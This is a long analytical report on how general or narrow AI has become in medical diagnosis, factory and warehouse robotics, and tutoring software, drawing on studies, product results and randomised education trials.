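The best real-world study of a general model is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes with an explanation. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

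Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also took part in the research. Even so, AI Consult has better evidence from ordinary practice than most of the devices on the FDA's list, and it covers conditions ranging from coughs to high blood pressure. The product is still fairly limited in scope, since it comments on the clinician's notes and does not respond to requests.

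Specialised and general models can also work together. RadFabric, another system that Yi and colleagues describe, combines the results of 14 specialised chest X-ray models and two models that handle both images and text, then produces a diagnosis with an explanation. Hospitals could therefore give doctors a broad assistant that draws on dozens of narrow models, which would make sense wherever the narrow ones remained cheaper or more accurate.

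### What doctors and patients use without clearance

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software for hospital administration and general wellness. It also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the reasons for each recommendation themselves. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA has recently loosened its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software.

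Much of the general AI in medicine falls, or may fall, into these gaps. In a survey by the American Medical Association, two-thirds of American doctors said they had used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Much of this use was for paperwork, such as notes and discharge instructions. Patients also ask AI about their symptoms. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Outsiders can't check that figure, and it includes people asking about insurance as well as illness.

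"Intended use" is a weak limit on general products because a company that sells a chatbot for every purpose doesn't have to declare a medical purpose. Aidoc needs FDA clearance before its software may flag appendicitis, but a patient with stomach pain can ask about appendicitis using a chatbot that the FDA has never assessed for this. Covington notes that the August discussion paper does not explain which generative functions count as devices. Until the FDA settles this, its rules will restrict specialised diagnostic products more tightly than the general ones that compete with them for patients' attention.

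### Model, product and permitted scope in diagnosis

**Model scope.** Most authorised devices probably still run on models at G.1 or G.2, and CARE probably does too. This could change well before 2050, because software that drafts reports and answers a doctor's questions needs a model that can write as well as read images. However, every scanner with built-in noise reduction counts as a deployment, and hospitals have many scanners but might have only one general assistant. Most deployments could therefore still run on narrow models even if doctors spent most of their time with a general one.

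The forecast is stronger for product scope, because a product can add many tasks and still count as narrow. Aidoc went from one finding to eleven, and a future version with two hundred would still offer a fixed list of tasks within one domain. The forecast would be wrong if most products let doctors ask for whatever they wanted. Chatbots already allow this, and AI Consult shows that a general model can help in a clinic even when doctors can't make open-ended requests.

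**Permitted scope.** Every device on the FDA's list has a declared use, and the European Union has a similar system for medical devices, in addition to its AI Act. The forecast that AI will stay narrow is therefore strongest when it is about the permitted uses of products sold for diagnosis. It is weakest for general assistants that hospitals adopt for paperwork and doctors then use for a second opinion, because only the hospital's own rules limit what that software may do. The forecast also depends on the FDA continuing to clear AI for specific uses, and in August 2026 the agency began asking publicly whether it should assess some AI more the way doctors are assessed.

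## Are robots and planning systems in factories and logistics becoming general?

Most factory robots are even narrower than diagnostic software, whose makers keep to a short list of findings largely because they need clearance for each use. No regulator gives factory robots a list of permitted tasks. To set up a welding robot, an engineer guides its arm through a series of positions and stores them as a program. The arm then repeats that path to within a fraction of a millimetre. A clamp holds each car door in the same place, so the robot doesn't need to find it. If the door is two centimetres out of position, the weld will be too. Some robots have a camera that corrects for small shifts, but a different job still requires a new program and often a new tool on the end of the arm.

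A visual inspection model works much like the supervised chest X-ray classifier described earlier. Developers train it on photographs of one part, taken under fixed lighting and labelled good or defective by inspectors. Many factories produce too few defects to train a model this way, so some models learn only from good parts and flag anything that looks different. In both cases, a model that finds scratches on phone casings can't inspect loaves of bread.

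A warehouse fleet controller assigns mobile robots to fetch shelves and plans their routes so that the robots don't collide or block one another. Its inputs are orders, positions and battery levels in one building. It may coordinate thousands of machines better than any person could, but it can't handle any other kind of problem.

Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

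Many of these machines do not use AI in any useful sense, since an arm that replays stored positions doesn't learn or perceive anything. The forecast for 2050 is about AI, so the five million machines can't all count as evidence for it, and they are better evidence of what factories like to buy.

### How a vision-language-action model produces movement

The main attempt to make robots less specialised is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such model from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up.

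The company built the robot model from Gemma 3, a small Google model already trained on images and text. The robot model therefore started with some ability to recognize a fridge and interpret the word "open", but it had not yet been trained to move an arm.

It learned this from demonstrations. In a typical one, a person operates a robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands that the person sends. Training then adjusts the model so that the recorded commands become as probable as possible, given what the robot had just seen and what the prompt asked for:

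maximise the average of log P(next actions | recent observations, prompt)

This is close to how a language model learns to fill in missing text, with motor commands in place of words.

When the robot is working, a smaller part of the model called the action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a plan of 50 commands. Most of the robots in the company's tests take 50 commands a second, so a plan covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then the model makes a new plan. An ordinary feedback controller turns each command into motion at the joints.

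Besides naming the task, such as peeling vegetables, the prompt can specify the next step ("pick up the peeler"), a speed, a quality score of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. A second model can generate a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards and add it to the prompt. This helps when words are too vague to convey details such as where to grip a handle.

### Why robot data are scarce

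Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Hardly anyone had a reason to record the joint positions and motor commands of a robot making a sandwich, so robot companies have to produce most of this data themselves.

*ActionCodec2* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings. Fifty people working full-time could produce that much in a year, so a rich company can buy that much data, but varied data is harder to buy. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, their model did much worse at unfamiliar tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

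They also found a way to use the poor recordings that developers usually throw away. They trained eight versions of the model on folding laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without labels for speed and quality. With labels, the model kept improving as they added worse recordings, because the training process could separate good technique from bad, but without labels the worse recordings could make it worse at folding. Robots can therefore supply some of their own training data, including their failures, so the shortage of data is less severe than it looked a few years ago.

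### Tests in new homes and on new robots

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as to tidy objects, open furniture or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than the company's two previous models did.

Across the whole set of experiments, the success rate was often above 90% for tasks in the training data. It was 60–80% for new tasks, and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. *The failure rate therefore at least doubled when something important was new.*

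π0.7 successfully folded shirts 80% of the time on a heavy, two-armed industrial robot that nobody had ever recorded folding laundry. The model had learned to fold from smaller, lighter robots, whose operators tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the industrial robot, it used a vertical grasp that suited the longer arms.

Ten of the company's most experienced operators succeeded 80.6% of the time. They also knew the smaller robots but had never folded a shirt with the industrial one. This fairly compares a model with a person controlling the same machine for the first time, but it doesn't show that the robot folds shirts as well or as quickly as a person does by hand.

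On familiar tasks, the general model π0.7 also matched separate models that the company had tuned for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. This is evidence that a robot need not be specialized to do difficult tasks well. But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of those specialized models at work, and versions trained without such recordings did worse.

Long, unfamiliar tasks remain a weakness. π0.7 couldn't load a sweet potato into an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a model on the spoken instructions from several of these sessions, and the robot could do the tasks without help about as well as it had with coaching.

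The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the task was. The training data contained two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and a public dataset in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues accept that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks are new, but argue that recombining familiar skills is just as useful in practice. That may be true in factories too, but only if the recombination works on parts and machines that look nothing like a kitchen, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether it does.

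### Google DeepMind's results with hands and grippers

Google DeepMind, which has more money and larger models, has reported more uneven results. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a model in July that controls humanoids "from feet to fingertips" as well as ordinary robot arms. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives success rates from the company's own tests:

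| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
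| Franka Duo arms, gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Collecting varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The simple grippers did best overall, and they are also what most factories would use. The tasks differ, so the table isn't a fair comparison of hands and grippers, but dropping a part one time in four would be unacceptable in any factory. The robots also still need to move faster, as DeepMind acknowledges, according to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026).

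Until quite recently, robots performed poorly in altered settings. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports tests on real robots in which researchers changed the background, added distracting objects or replaced the object the robot had to handle. Every version of the model they tested had a low success rate with new objects. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's earlier models for two robots as specialists that could do little beyond variations of the tasks they had trained on.

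The change since then has been quick. Innovation Post reports that DeepMind can adapt Gemini Robotics 2 to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of training. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a more dexterous and reliable successor in November, so the July figures may already be too low for the company's best model.

### Can a chatbot run a robot?

If the models behind chatbots could control robots directly, factories would get general-purpose AI without waiting for anyone to collect more recordings. Two benchmarks from November 2026 suggest that they can, but badly. One of them, *WorldLeague* (2026), has 60 simulated robot tasks, grouped by the physical ability each requires, such as reshaping a scene. The best of the 13 AI systems tested, the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2, scored 28.58 out of 100 for progress and fully completed 13 of the 60 tasks.

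*OmniAct* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with a model built for robot control, using simulated robots whose bodies neither had controlled before. On the task types that both attempted, the robot model succeeded 64.7% of the time and Astra 41.1%. Astra kept trying new solutions after failing, but even with twice as many steps it was still 9.9 percentage points behind.

ARC Prize found that the same company's model can beat most people at unfamiliar computer games, so its trouble with a simulated arm supports Yann LeCun's point that the physical world is different. Still, 41% is well above zero for a model that was not built for robots. The specialist that beat it was also fairly general, since it could operate many kinds of robot bodies.

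### Humanoids in plants and warehouses

Humanoid robots are supposed to be general because they can use the tools, stairs and shelves that people already use, but sales so far are small. Commercial and professional buyers bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, roughly one for every 85 industrial robots installed that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). In the same year, suppliers in the federation's sample sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots, which mostly move goods.

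Many of the humanoids were not doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions bought many of them, as did companies that wanted data to improve their AI models. She also said that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants" (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, Reuters, in The Straits Times).

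Robot makers report more encouraging results. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours. Agility Robotics said the same month that its Digit robots had moved over 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Neither claim comes from an independent audit. Even if both claims are accurate, the robots at each site looked general-purpose but did one repetitive job.

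Figures for speed are harder to find. The most useful may come from UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, which has little reason to understate their productivity. It told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its robots were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes.

The International Federation of Robotics takes a similar view of the whole market, describing most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on human teleoperation. It attributes the slow uptake to safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case in industry. Its members include makers of conventional robots, who might not welcome competition from humanoids, but it also represents the robot industry as a whole and so has an interest in sounding optimistic.

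Bank of America expects far more, with 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If the second figure means annual sales, and if the bank counts humanoids roughly as the federation does, sales would have to almost triple every year from 2025. Phones and electric cars have grown very fast at times, so this isn't absurd. But buyers who want robots for training data will eventually have enough data, and after that the robots will have to do enough useful work to justify their cost.

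### Brooks's argument about touch

The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. They hope robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people working or from teleoperation, but human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense.

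Brooks also disputes the usual argument that neural networks will learn dexterity from raw data the way they learned speech, images and text. He replies that in each of those fields, engineers had already found a good way to capture and prepare the data. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from decades of work on how to encode sound for human ears, and nobody has done the equivalent for touch.

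He also objects to legs. A full-size walking robot uses a lot of energy to stay upright and releases that energy if it falls, so he advises people to keep at least three metres away. He expects that in 15 years there will be many robots called humanoids, but they will have wheels, varying numbers of arms, and hands that look nothing like ours.

Robots without a sense of touch already do tasks that seem to need one. π0.7 takes camera images and joint positions as input, and the cameras on the robot's wrists may show enough about contact for it to fold a shirt or peel a cucumber. Developers could also add touch sensors and record data from them, as Amazon has done with Vulcan, a warehouse robot that can sense how hard it is pushing.

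DeepMind's results fit Brooks's argument better. Apollo succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. People start a bulb's thread largely by feel, whereas unscrewing it takes much less care. Brooks's argument is probably right about human-like hands for now but too pessimistic about grippers, which is consistent with his own prediction about what robots will look like.

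Brooks's forecast is a weaker argument for narrow AI in 2050. He expects robot bodies to be specialised, but one broad model could control many of them. His 15-year forecast also ends in 2040.

### Why production lines reward fixed tasks

A success rate of 90% would be an impressive result in a research paper and a disaster on an assembly line. Take an invented station that handles one part a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, where a worker needs two minutes to clear up after each failure:

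| Success per part | Failures per shift | Time spent clearing up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 48 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 99% | About 5 | About 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1 every two shifts | About 1 minute |

The real loss could be larger, because a stopped station holds up the stations on either side of it. A general robot might therefore have to cut its failure rate from 10% to 0.1% before a manager would let it replace a fixed machine. Developers can get closer to that rate by training the robot heavily on one job, but then the factory is using a general model as a specialist.

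**Cycle time** also favours specialised robots. A line moves at the pace of its slowest station, so a robot that takes 12 seconds over a 10-second job slows the entire line. A conventional arm follows a path that engineers have shortened over months, while a vision-language-action model has to keep processing camera images and replanning. That helps if parts move around, but factories have spent a century making sure they don't, so the replanning is mostly wasted time.

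Safety rules also favor robots with narrow tasks. Under ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, whoever installs a robot has to assess the risks of the whole application, including the tool, the part and the layout of the workspace. This is manageable if the arm always moves a car door from A to B, but much harder if anybody can ask the robot to fetch something, since the object might be a cushion or a can of solvent. Walking humanoids pose another problem, because the usual response to an emergency is to cut the power, and a robot that has to balance would then fall over.

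A factory that makes 40 units of one product on Monday and 60 of another on Tuesday may spend most of its automation budget on programming and fixtures. A robot that takes instructions would avoid much of that cost. The International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming and integration to open automation to new kinds of customers. General robots will probably spread first among businesses that could never justify buying a conventional robot. If so, they would add to the five million existing narrow machines for some time before replacing many of them.

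### Amazon's fleet and driverless vehicles

Warehouses are less uniform than car plants because the goods vary so much. Amazon has mostly responded by building a different robot for each job. In July 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, across a network of more than 300 buildings. Hercules carries shelves to workers, Proteus moves carts through areas where people walk, and Vulcan stows items in fabric compartments. Amazon's engineers report that Vulcan's stowing system handled over 500,000 items in one warehouse at about human speed and packing density. A person in the same warehouse could do all these jobs, and also repair a shelf or help an injured colleague.

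At the same time, Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements. The company expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon calls it a foundation model because it learned from the movements of a very large number of robots in many buildings, and because engineers can adapt it to several traffic problems. But like Aidoc's CARE, it covers only a small set of related tasks, all involving warehouse traffic.

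Driverless taxis have become extremely capable at driving without becoming general. They can't carry a passenger's suitcase to the door, for example. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Waymo did the analysis itself, but a peer-reviewed journal published it.

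Driverless freight is at an earlier stage. In spring 2025 Aurora, an American company, began hauling commercial loads between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, although the software kept driving. Human truck drivers also check the load, deal with paperwork and change plans when a customer's gate is locked. Freight companies may reorganise the work so that depot staff do those jobs and the software only drives.

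### Demand forecasting

Logistics companies and retailers also use AI to forecast demand. Retailers have to predict how many units of each product they will sell in each shop. Until recently, they trained a forecasting model on their own sales, and a retailer of winter coats could not use a model trained on milk sales.

Pretrained forecasting models may remove that limit. In *Chronos* (2024), Ansari and colleagues at Amazon rescaled each series of numbers, sorted its values into a fixed set of bins and treated each bin as a word. They then trained a language-model architecture to predict the next "word", using a large collection of series about subjects such as energy, transport and sales.

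Amazon's researchers tested Chronos on 42 datasets. On the 27 that were not in its training data, it was about as accurate as models trained on those datasets, and occasionally more accurate. This seriously weakens the view that each business will always need its own model. Purpose-built models still had one advantage. Chronos used only the past values of a single series, while a retailer's own model might also account for a promotion starting on Friday. The researchers addressed this in Chronos-2, released in October 2025, which accepts related series and outside information such as prices and holidays.

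Chronos is hard to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it covers many subjects but only continues series of numbers. It can forecast coat sales, electricity use or hospital admissions without retraining, but it can't explain a forecast to a manager or write to a supplier. G.2 seems about right. If models of this type become standard, logistics will have fewer forecasting models, each used much more widely, and most will still be narrow.

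### Is physical work where the forecast is strongest?

Machines that handle goods will still be narrow in 2050, at least in the work they do each day. The best robot models fail at a fifth or more of unfamiliar tasks, and even a few failures cause serious problems on a production line. Factories also keep buying hundreds of thousands of fixed-purpose machines a year. The 2016 Stanford panel's expectation of narrowly defined robots is better supported here than any similar forecast about office work.

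The models inside the robots may be more general than the robots' jobs. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test service in which customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune the company's general model and run the result over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A packaging firm could start with a model that can also make espresso and fine-tune it for a robot that only packs boxes, because that is all the firm wants the robot to do.

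Such a model would probably still count as narrow in 2050 under the earlier test, which is whether it can write, calculate and interpret images as well as a skilled adult. This test makes the forecast rather easy to meet, because a robot that could do every manual job in a factory but couldn't write a letter would count as narrow.

The opposite problem, a single-task robot that runs on a general-purpose model, may be more common. Gemini Robotics 2 has a separate reasoning model that talks to people, plans the steps of a job, searches the web and passes each movement to the vision-language-action model. The reasoning model does not yet monitor tasks reliably. Innovation Post reports that it correctly estimated a task's progress, to the nearest fifth, 57.4% of the time. But if robot makers settle on this two-part design, even a robot that only packs boxes might contain a general-purpose model,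 and the forecast about model scope would then be wrong for warehouse robots.

Limits on what a system is permitted to do are a weaker reason to expect narrow AI here than in medicine. A safety assessment restricts what a robot may do in a particular workspace, but the employer can commission another assessment, and has good reason to if the robot could do a second job. The forecast that AI will stay narrow is weakest in the planning office. A logistics planner can already ask a general assistant to summarise a shipping contract, write to a late supplier or produce a program that compares routes. None of the obstacles that hold back robots apply to this work.

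## What has happened to specialised tutoring software in education?

General chatbots met fewer obstacles in education than in factories or hospitals, because tutoring software needs no robotics and no clearance from a regulator like the FDA before pupils can use it. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a school that wanted an AI tutor usually bought software for a single subject. Now pupils can ask one program about every subject, and many of the newer tutoring products are general chatbots with restrictions added.

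### How an intelligent tutoring system works

A classic intelligent tutoring system combines a model of one subject, an estimate of what the pupil knows, and a rule for choosing the next problem.

Specialists write the subject model by hand, as rules for correct steps and common mistakes. Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 17. If she writes 3x = 12, the program matches her step to the rule for subtracting the same number from both sides. If she writes 3x = 22, it matches her step to a rule for adding 5 instead of subtracting it, and shows the hint written for that mistake. The program has no useful response to a mistake that nobody anticipated.

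To estimate what the pupil knows, many programs use a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. The program stores a probability *p* that she has mastered each skill. After a correct answer it calculates

q = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

and after a wrong one

q = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

Here *s* is the chance that a pupil who has the skill slips up, and *g* is the chance that a pupil without it guesses correctly. The program then allows for a chance *t* that she learned the skill from the problem, so the new *p* is q + (1 − q)t. If *p* starts at 0.4, with *s* and *t* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.2, a correct answer raises it to about 0.78 and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.17.

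The program typically keeps setting problems on a skill until *p* passes 0.95. In this example, that takes three correct answers in a row.

Writing the rules was slow. Developers commonly estimated 200 to 300 hours of work for each hour of teaching, and little of that work could be reused for other subjects. This is why each tutor described by the 2016 Stanford panel covered only one field. But building them by hand also made these tutors accurate. The assessment company No More Marking points out that such systems can get close to zero errors, especially by a second edition.

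They also taught fairly well. VanLehn's 2011 review found that software tutors that responded to each step raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations (SD), almost as much as human tutors at 0.79. Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 meta-analysis of 50 evaluations found a median gain of 0.66 SD over ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. However, the gain averaged 0.73 SD on tests written locally and only 0.13 SD on standardised tests, so pupils may have learned mainly what the software drilled. Even 0.13 SD is respectable compared with the median of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials that used standardised tests to evaluate educational programmes, a figure cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

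### Students adopted chatbots, and schools restricted them afterwards

In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2024, 26% of American teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of a year earlier. About one in three teachers in the OECD's international survey that year said they used AI in their work. Both figures are two years old and probably too low now. According to Contractor and Reyes, over 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. People of college age account for almost half of its traffic, and over a quarter of their questions are about learning.

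Some of this use has undermined specialised tutors. ALEKS, a maths tutor from the publisher McGraw Hill, long predates ChatGPT. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) examined 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS over ten years, comparing word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

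Cosyn and Kurd-Misto work for McGraw Hill, and FutureEd notes that their paper has not been peer reviewed. But if they are right about the cause, chatbots are harming both students' practice and the software's estimates of what students know. A program that estimates mastery from answers will treat a pasted answer as evidence of skill and move the student on too early.

Schools and software companies have responded by building tutors from general models. The simplest way is to give the model written instructions. Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* describes a custom version of ChatGPT that asks the student guiding questions, while the ordinary version explains the whole solution. A developer can also give the model the lesson, the correct answer and a list of common misconceptions.

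Products with many users need more engineering. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, has a separate maths agent that checks the student's work and passes the result to the part that chats with the student. The agent also used to work out the remaining steps of a problem. When Khan Academy limited it to the steps the student had already done, Khanmigo gave away the answer 50% less often.

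General models also make the older kind of tutor cheaper to build. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which ChatGPT wrote worked solutions for maths problems. Participants who saw these solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Human-written help produced somewhat smaller gains, but the difference could have been due to chance. A company could therefore use a general model to write the hints for a narrow program, then sell the program without the model. This could increase the number of narrow tutors, which high building costs had limited.

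### The Turkish experiment

The best-known evidence for restricting a chatbot comes from Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, pupils practised it with one of three kinds of help, depending on their class:

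- their notes and textbook
- "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT's
- "GPT Tutor", which looked the same but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, along with the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes

They then took an exam on similar problems with no help at all. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor and textbook groups scored about the same.

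An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks into the cause. The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it this ten times for each of 57 problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But wrong answers did not seem to explain most of the harm, which the researchers think more likely came from pupils copying answers instead of working through the problems. Pupils in the GPT Base group did not notice that they had learned less.

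Both groups used the same model, so the experiment gives unusually clear evidence about the product built on it. However, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them, so the effect of withholding alone is uncertain. GPT Tutor also taught no better than a textbook. Today's models make far fewer mistakes at this level than GPT-4 did, but students could be even more tempted to copy from a more reliable model.

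### Trials since then

Unrestricted chatbots do not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI, and they did better on a test immediately afterwards. They still seemed to be ahead a week later, though by then the gap was close to what chance could produce.

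The result may have differed from Turkey's because of how the students used AI. In the chat logs, 61% of those who used it only asked it to explain things or otherwise worked alongside it, while another 9% had it do the work for them. The 9% submitted much better essays than the control group, but their advantage had vanished a week later, when they had to write without AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 9% was only a handful of people and students chose how to use the chatbot.

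**Guided use of general chatbots.** In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, first-year pupils at senior secondary schools studied English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a gain of 0.31 SD on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 SD in English alone. Teachers introduced each topic, and pupils worked from carefully written prompts. The sessions took place after school, so the extra lessons could account for some of the gain.

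*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. Instructors designed whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them first. Scores rose on supervised exams taken without AI, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.51 standard deviations in the class-level analysis. The trial could not show which designs worked.

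**Custom tutors.** *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) describes a Harvard physics trial that compared an AI tutor with a class covering the same material. The team wrote instructions for the tutor lesson by lesson, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The students, fewer than 200 in all, learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time (KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*). This is a stronger comparison than most because the class was well taught, but it covers a small part of one course at a university whose students are unusually good at studying alone.

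In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people AI tutoring, human tutoring or neither for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. AI and expert human tutors produced statistically equivalent gains. The study was run by a company, Handshake AI. Preparing students for a multiple-choice exam is also an easier test of tutoring than teaching them through a school year.

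*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM was a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. When a pupil got a question wrong, either a human tutor helped by chat, or LearnLM drafted the messages and a tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a tiny change and found factual errors in 0.1% of them.

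Pupils helped by LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by human tutors alone and 56.2% for those given written hints. The advantage over human tutors alone could be anywhere from slightly negative to 12.4 percentage points.

Tutor CoPilot also leaves the human tutor in charge, and pupils never see it. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which a random half of 783 online tutors got a button that suggests ways to respond to a pupil's mistake. They taught 1,013 pupils in Grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States. Pupils whose tutors had the button were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a session, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The trial could not measure an effect on end-of-year exams because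 pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The schools used it in daily remedial maths sessions, where it was set to coach pupils instead of giving answers. Scores rose, but only by about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

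| Trial | AI | Compared with | Result on later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | GPT-4, unrestricted | Notes and textbook | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey | GPT-4, hints only | Notes and textbook | −0.01 SD |
| Middlebury | ChatGPT, unrestricted | Study without AI | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD after a week |
| Nigeria | Copilot, guided by teachers | No extra sessions | +0.23 SD in English |
| 19 universities | Instructors' own designs | Classes that had to wait | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
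| Tennessee | Khanmigo, set to coach | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Britain | LearnLM, checked by tutors | Human tutors alone | +5.5 points |
| Southern US | Tutor CoPilot, seen only by tutors | Tutors without it | +4 points |

The Turkish figures are the change in exam marks divided by the spread of marks in the textbook group. Pupils in all these trials answered the final questions without using AI, but most took the test soon after the lessons. None of the results shows what happens to pupils who use AI throughout their schooling.

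The rows don't fairly compare restricted and unrestricted chatbots, because the pupils, the subjects and the alternatives they were tested against all differ. Experiments that vary how people use the same tool are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four, steering people towards doing their own thinking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, people learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice reduced copying but did not improve exam results.

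Small studies are weak evidence. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of AI in mathematics, includes one study of 60 pupils with an effect of +1.62 SD and another of 86 pupils with an effect of −0.40 SD.

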